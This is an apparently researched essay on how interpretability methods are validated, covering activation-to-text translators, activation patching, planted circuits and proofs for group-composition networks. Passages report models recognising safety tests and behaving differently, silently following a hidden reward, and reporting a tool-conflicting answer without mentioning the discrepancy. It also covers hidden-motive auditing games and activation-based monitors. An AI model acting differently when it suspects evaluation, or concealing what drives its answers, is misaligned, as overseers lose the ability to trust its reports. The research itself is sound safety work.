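Suppose there are only two activations, (4, 0) from a recipe and (0, 4) from a poem. Their mean is (2, 2), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 2² + 2² = 8. If the reconstructor returns (3, 1) for the recipe and (1, 3) for the poem, each squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A reconstructor that always returned the mean, whatever the text, would score 0. The real systems scored 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

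Now suppose the verbalizer writes "a poem" for the recipe and "a recipe" for the poem, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "a poem" into (3, 1) and "a recipe" into (1, 3). Both translations are false, but the FVE is still 0.75. As *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out, training favours a text when the reconstructor can use it to reduce the error. It therefore favours true sentences only if they happen to be the most useful for reconstruction.

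In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented much the same method, had already found evidence of this problem. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took this figure mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

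A complete swap of meanings is unlikely, because both models start out trained on English. Smaller errors are easier to imagine. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty, a translation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The name is wrong, but it conveys Korea, history and monarchy to the reconstructor in one word.

The two models might also have developed a private code, in which the choice of words or the order of the passages carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so they found little sign of a code. This is good evidence that the exact wording matters little, but it doesn't show that the passages are true, because a false claim is still false after it is paraphrased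 or translated. When they rewrote the passages to remove contradictions, the FVE fell substantially. The contradictory claims had evidently been helping the reconstructor, although at least one claim in each contradiction must have been false.

### How many of the claims are false?

Some of the claims in a translation are about the text the model was processing, and anyone with the text can check them. One translation from the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. To measure how often translations make false claims, the researchers had a smaller Claude model split them into claims and judge each one against the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or work and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were at least related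 to the subject. Kircher's errors were mostly the opposite, since he accounted for nearly every sign but got the theme wrong.

The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose, but the translations became more informative. On five tests with known answers, such as a user's occupation, the verbalizers for three Claude models improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. It had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of quality.

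Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones without the text. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right subject did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one, as one would expect if the reconstructor uses false claims that are close to the truth. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

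Claims that recurred in the translations of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single details. But these repetitions are not independent evidence. Neighbouring activations carry much of the same information, and the same verbalizer translates all of them, so it can repeat the same mistake.

Both rules come from claims about the text. People most want to check claims about what the model is planning or has noticed, and no document records that. It seems reasonable to expect at least as many errors in those claims, but nobody has measured the rate.

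### Editing a translation to change the model

Since researchers can alter a network as well as observe it, they can test some of these claims by intervention. In the rabbit example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the translation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, *R*, and took the difference:

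**Δ** = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

They then added a multiple of **Δ** to the model's real activation at the end of the first line. With a large enough multiple, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a direction associated with mice might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. To avoid this problem, a second experiment had the user ask Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the translations, and when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" there and added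 the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random direction had less effect. Because the edit contained no odd numbers for the model to copy, this is better evidence that the translation had picked up something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

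These experiments support only the words that changed, because whatever the original and edited texts have in common should largely cancel out in **Δ**. The rabbit translation still contained the invented white jacket when the researchers edited it, and the edit worked anyway.

The best confirmation of the translations came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the translations had referred to Russian well before that, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. The translations had led them to a specific and surprising prediction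 that the training data could have disproved.

In another case, the user asked for a sum and told the model to work it out with a tool for running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this. The translations also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That seems sensible, but the tracing supports only the claim about the arithmetic, and a more suspicious reader could have taken the same translations as evidence of a plan to deceive.

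### Suspicions the model does not write down

Anthropic used the method in safety checks before it released Opus 4.6. A model might behave well only because it recognises a safety test. Anthropic reports that translations showed signs of such recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

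The researchers calculated these percentages by translating the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counting the transcript if any translation referred to a test. If the 50 translations were independent, 26% of transcripts would count even if only six in every thousand translations referred to a test. A verbalizer that occasionally makes things up could produce a figure like that through errors alone. Such errors would not easily explain why it referred to tests so much more often on test material than in ordinary conversations, unless it was reacting to the format. Some of the translations that counted were little more than statements that the text looked like a SWE-bench problem, which a model can represent without concluding anything about its own situation.

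To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction to the model's activations, derived from a prompt telling the model it was being tested. References to tests became more common in the translations, and subtracting the direction made them rarer. Rewriting test questions to sound more like real requests also left the frequency of these references the same or lower on all eleven tests they tried. The measure therefore responds to something relevant, but the researchers recommend it only for comparisons.

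Translations can also miss things. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but translations of the activations right beside those words contained no sign of that suspicion. A translation without signs of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

In a separate audit, an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with translations and in under 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. The translations helped, but most attempts still failed. When the researchers trained on activations from a later layer instead, the translations mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never the motive behind them.

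### What if the warm start is false?

The warm start is the only stage that gives the verbalizer examples of good translations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an independent experiment that varied only this stage, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters first ended each of Claude's guesses with a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to everything it wrote, but stopped within 100 steps of the later training. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space in a text of limited length.

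Next they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, through devices such as metaphors about merchants. This also disappeared quickly. After 100 steps, 9% of translations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. So the training removes useless material even when it is hard to separate from the rest.

Finally, they asked Claude to make false statements related to the text. For a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The experimenters then compared the result with ordinary training:

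| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| true claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| true claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended with nearly the same score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. With the ordinary warm start, later training made the translations less accurate.

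This is probably because Claude, even when told to lie, nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A translation usually ends with a passage about that word, and a system trained on this passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The opening passages, which contain most of what would interest a human reader, may add very little to the score.

The experiment used a small, dated model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Its error rates don't apply to Opus 4.6, whose translations were far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61. But the experiment shows that translations with a high FVE can have almost any level of accuracy.

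### Kircher's Latin as a test case

Suppose someone had scored Kircher in the same way. A pupil who has learned the meaning Kircher gave each sign, but has never seen the obelisk, gets only the Latin and has to draw the signs. Take the formula "words spoken by Osiris", which Kircher turned into a sentence about Typhon, moisture and the watchfulness of Anubis. The pupil draws the snake for "life", the ripple of water for "moisture", the eye for "watchfulness", and so on through all seven signs. If the Latin includes Kircher's usual reference numbers, the pupil can also put the signs in order, and so reconstructs the formula perfectly even though the translation is nonsense.

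The pupil would do worse on the block where Kircher read two different birds as a "lunar genius", probably drawing the same bird twice. Even so, Kircher's translation might well score higher than a correct one. A pupil given "words spoken by Osiris" couldn't tell which signs the scribe had used, because scribes often had a choice of spellings. Counting recovered signs measures how well a translator kept track of the signs, as Kircher did, and not whether the translator understood them.

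Training would have removed the verbs and pious phrases that Kircher added to every inscription, leaving a list of nouns that were all still wrong.

An Egyptian scribe who had learned Latin but never heard of Kircher would turn the same Latin into a hymn about moisture, which would look nothing like the original. From a correct translation, the scribe would write something with the same meaning as the original, perhaps in a different spelling. The scribe can't undo Kircher's errors as the pupil can, because the scribe didn't learn from Kircher. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks by comparing the reconstructor that trained alongside the verbalizer with an independent one, and by judging each claim separately. However, nobody already knows how to write activations the way the scribe knows how to write hieroglyphs. An independent reconstructor also has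 to learn from activations paired with texts, and somebody has to supply those texts.

### Asking questions instead

Another approach is to train on questions whose answers are known. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to play Taboo, hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word, "tree". Adding more varied training tasks consistently improved the results.

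These oracles are trained on right answers instead of the round trip, so training no longer rewards useful falsehoods. But researchers can supply right answers only for some kinds of question, and for the rest they have to hope the training generalises. A question can also suggest its own answer, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to the question of whether the model is thinking about Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to get past an electronic lock, invented a story about a memorable brand name.

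An activation oracle can answer a question correctly without revealing anything about how the model interpreted the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any good reader could. Natural language autoencoders have the same weakness, since their translations sometimes quote the input word for word.

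Better tests check for information that the text does not state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages and checks whether the translations identify each writer's native language, which the model can't or won't give when asked. The translations can't simply copy the answer from the essay, but a verbalizer that had reconstructed enough of the essay might still guess the language from the writer's mistakes.

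### Monitors in use

Anthropic has gone ahead although these problems are unsolved. Lindsey explains that monitoring has become more urgent because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If the written reasoning omits something important, the obvious place to look for it is in the activations.

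A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every activation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens of transcript. Investigators have to choose which passages to translate, and may choose the wrong ones. Missing a problem this way is worse than getting a false alarm, because investigators can follow up a false alarm with other methods, as the researchers did with the answers in Russian. If no warning appears, they have no reason to investigate further. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

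## What can serve as a key for a neural network?

In 1866 the Canopus Decree let Egyptologists test their method of reading hieroglyphs on a new text with a Greek translation, and the method passed. Neural networks have no such translation, so researchers use other tests. They alter a network and observe its behavior, plant a known answer in a network, or try to prove that an explanation accounts for the network's performance. These tests support different claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another.

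In November 2026 Hu and colleagues separated the claims that researchers most often confuse. Suppose that some neurons have different activations for "the key" and "the keys":

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| the neurons carry information about number | a probe can predict singular or plural from their activations |
| the network uses this information | changing the activations changes the verb the network chooses |
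| the neurons store the subject's number until the verb arrives | changing them has the effects this job predicts, and not those that other jobs predict |

Neuroscience has examples of both gaps. Experimenters can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will classify the object. A zebra finch recovers its song after permanent damage to a certain brain region, but suddenly silencing the same region disrupts other circuits further along, and the song breaks down at once. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region produces the song. In artificial neural networks, removing a part can instead make it look less important than it is, because later layers sometimes compensate for the loss.

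Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism also includes how its parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, the activity recovered after experimenters briefly silenced one side of a motor area, but not after they silenced both. Either side could evidently keep the plan going, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

### Swapping activations

The usual way to test whether a network uses something is activation patching, which replaces some of its activations with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

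1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activations in place of that part's own.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Patching can show that a reading refers to information the network never uses. Researchers also test whole circuits by replacing all activations outside them with zeros, average activations or activations from another input. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of the methods that found the circuits.

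Makelov and colleagues found a subtler problem when researchers swap only one direction in a part's activations. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. The first and third units hold the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5:

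| What the researcher swaps | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the average of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap succeeds, although swapping either of its units alone has no effect. The average of units 1 and 2 is 0.5 for an input of 1 and 2.5 for an input of 5, so the patch adds 2 to both units. This activates unit 2, which is never active in normal use. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input in units 1 and 2 together.

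The same thing seemed to happen in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one layer to carry the order of the names. Swapping values along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Elsewhere in the model, a direction found by the same method kept nearly all its effect after this removal, so the method doesn't always mislead.

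Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The swap in GPT-2 had changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task and that three effects of this size combined would change the answer.

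The reply's main argument is that the genuine direction in the small network also fails the removal test. If a researcher removes the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output and swaps along what is left, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. This calculation does not scale the shortened direction back to length one, although the original definition of a patch requires it. With that scaling, the output is 5, but it is also 5 for the misleading direction. Either way, the test cannot pick out the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in so simple a case, since describing the hidden units differently would make them exchange roles.

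Part of the dispute is about what a successful swap shows. The swap may have made the model use a route it doesn't normally use. That matters to someone who claims to have found where the model normally stores the order of the names, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that interventions commonly create activations the network would never produce by itself. Suppose all natural activations for one kind of input lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but a patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway the network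 doesn't otherwise use, and the network may still produce the expected answer.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

To find out how often a method gives a wrong answer, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. InterpBench later provided semi-synthetic transformers trained to contain a prescribed circuit. In 2025, MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gave the field a common set of tasks for comparing methods. When the circuit is known, researchers can score a method poorly for returning the wrong parts, however plausible its answer sounds.

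A built network may be much tidier than a trained one, which could limit its use as a key. Similarly, Horapollo's book was a good guide to Renaissance emblems but not to the hieroglyphs on an obelisk.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to answer this objection by adding small pathways to four ordinary language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but could become active when an intervention pushed later layers out of their normal state. Liu and Chen then switched a pathway off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on it. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she".

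Liu and Chen focused on distributed alignment search, which learns a direction that produces the predicted answers when swapped. On the pronoun task, the search mostly found the planted pathways. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, they accounted for more than half of the chosen answer's margin in 81–100% of successful swaps. The search's swaps still counted as successful on 8–26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways, after Liu and Chen barred it from the region where the model's own signal should have been.

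Checking that the patched activations look natural is not enough. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that such a pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

Liu and Chen instead look further along the network. They force the activity of later neurons back into the range it has when the model normally gives the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended on abnormal activity by this measure. The barred search was more worrying in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of the search's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, since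 nobody knows the true mechanism there.

The low figure for standard interventions is only limited reassurance, because the measure can miss abnormal combinations of neurons. When Liu and Chen applied it to models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. This test can't show how often such pathways arise in ordinary training.

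### Models with a secret

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden motive or habit and ask other people to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four teams. Three found the hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

The answer in such a game is a motive or a habit, so researchers can use it to check whether investigators identified the right one. It is a weaker test of whether they understand the mechanism, because a team could find the motive by searching the training data without interpreting any activations. To measure what a tool contributes, researchers have to compare the same investigator's results with and without it, as Anthropic did for natural language autoencoders.

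Players also know that there is something to find, while a real auditor doesn't and has to decide what it means when a search finds nothing. Including some models without a secret would show how often investigators report a secret where there is none. A planted motive may also be easier or harder to detect than one that develops during ordinary training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts that purpose-built models can be useful but is more enthusiastic about studying normal ones.

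### Prediction and practical use

A reading is also more trustworthy if it correctly predicts what a network will do with inputs that weren't used to produce the reading. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in the text used to study the model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could mean "doctor" or "male". If it means "doctor" and makes the model choose the masculine, the model is biased. If it means "male", it may just be helping the model translate correctly. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could settle the question, but more text of the same kind could not.

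This test works only if rival readings disagree about the new inputs. Lee and colleagues also describe readings that failed outside their original setting. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and co-wrote the subspace paper, wants researchers to judge their methods by whether they help with a practical task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" without an objective measure. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores for reconstruction and readability, and he doubts they learned much. They learned more by comparing the autoencoders with simpler tools on specific tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but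 simple probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations) did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

His favourite example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to behave perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations for a prompt about being tested and a prompt about a real user, then subtracted this difference from its activations while it ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again without anything like a complete explanation of the network.

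Practical tasks can expose a method that only produces attractive readings. They are less useful for exposing a correct label with a false mechanism, such as Horapollo's goose. Google DeepMind's team accepts a related limit, which is that interpretability is weak at giving complete or precise explanations. It therefore prefers to investigate why a model took a particular harmful action rather than try to prove that a model has no bad intentions. That seems sensible for now, but it leaves open how anyone could check a claim that needs a complete explanation.

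### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers have come closest to complete explanations in small networks that learn to combine shuffles. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group.

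Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks by matrix multiplication. A *representation* assigns each rearrangement *a* a square grid of numbers, ρ(*a*), so that multiplying two grids gives the grid of the combined rearrangement:

ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*)

In the simplest useful representation, each grid contains one number, which is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd rearrangements combine to make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. In this account, the network calculates ρ(*ab*). For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the grid that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal of the result. The sum is largest when *c* is the right answer.

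Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and keeping only that part reduced its error by 70%. They reported finding the grids in the activations. Removing the components that were important under their explanation ruined performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same kind of network and could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the simple odd-and-even case. They found neurons that add two numbers, one for each rearrangement. This is how one such neuron works:

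| Place | Number if the first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to here | Number if the second moves the object from here to place 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If the object goes from place 1 to place 2 and then from place 2 to place 5, the neuron adds 2 and −2 and gets 0. The total is 0 only when the two places match, so a total of 0 means that the combined rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to place 5. Enough neurons of this kind, for different starting and finishing places, identify the answer. (Sets of rearrangements that share a number in this way are called cosets.)

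Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks by interventions:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| none | 99.99% |
| exchange the numbers for the two rearrangements | 1% |
| reverse the signs for one rearrangement only | 0% |
| reverse the signs for both | 100% |
| let neurons respond to negative totals as well as positive ones | 100% |

All these results agreed with the coset account. The last change reduced the networks' remaining error, an effect that Stander and colleagues said the matrix account did not predict. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted the coset account equally well.

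Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not be right. The results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have counted against the coset account, passing them was only weak evidence for it.

Both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron draws on a single representation, and its numbers are also the same across a coset. But neither group had described precisely how the neurons work together. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the networks use a small set of vectors that the representation's grids rearrange among themselves, with neurons for every pair of vectors in the set. This solved the old puzzle of why networks learn one representation far more often than another when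 both use four-by-four grids. The one they learn more often needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### From an explanation to a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned each into a guarantee about how many questions a network must answer correctly:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each question, calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
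3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network can depart from this preference.
4. Count the questions on which the preference is larger than the limit.

If the idealised network prefers the right answer by 10 points and the real one can differ by at most 3, the real one must also be right. If it can differ by 12, the proof says nothing about that question. A program could also guarantee the accuracy by trying all 14,400 questions, without any explanation, so a good explanation has to give a high guarantee in less time:

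| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy (100 networks) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trying every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, many of the failures did not fit the new account, for instance because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. All the networks had the properties the two earlier groups had noticed, so without the attempted proofs the researchers might well have believed they understood every one.

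The checking program must never return more than the network's true accuracy, even when given a false explanation. A natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score lacks this protection, since false sentences can raise it.

A low guarantee is harder to interpret. The coset account scored 0% because the proof had to use the worst case for everything the account left unspecified. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly harsh, and they don't treat the result as a refutation. A high guarantee also doesn't rule out a different explanation that would give an equally good guarantee.

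Later work has supported parts of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified version of the network, training drives each neuron towards a single basic representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu, Jaburi and colleagues with unifying the two 2023 accounts, but they claimed only to have taken a step towards this and to understand roughly half their networks.

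This case was favourable because the networks had one hidden layer, the right answers came from well-understood mathematics, and a computer could try every input in about two seconds. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list, and for much of what people ask of one, such as honest advice, nobody has defined the right output precisely enough to prove anything about it.

The following table also includes random-network controls:

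| Test | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random-network control | a finding that doesn't depend on training | the wrong explanation of something the network did learn |
| activation patching | information that is present but unused | a right answer produced by a route the network never normally takes |
| planted mechanism | a method that returns the wrong circuit | mistakes that arise only in naturally trained networks |
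| auditing game | a wrong account of a model's hidden motive | a wrong account of how the motive works inside the model |
| prediction on new inputs | a reading that holds only for familiar text | a rival reading that makes the same predictions |
| practical task | a method that is no better than a simpler one | a correct label with a false mechanism |
| proof of performance | gaps in an explanation that looked complete | a different explanation that gives an equally good guarantee |
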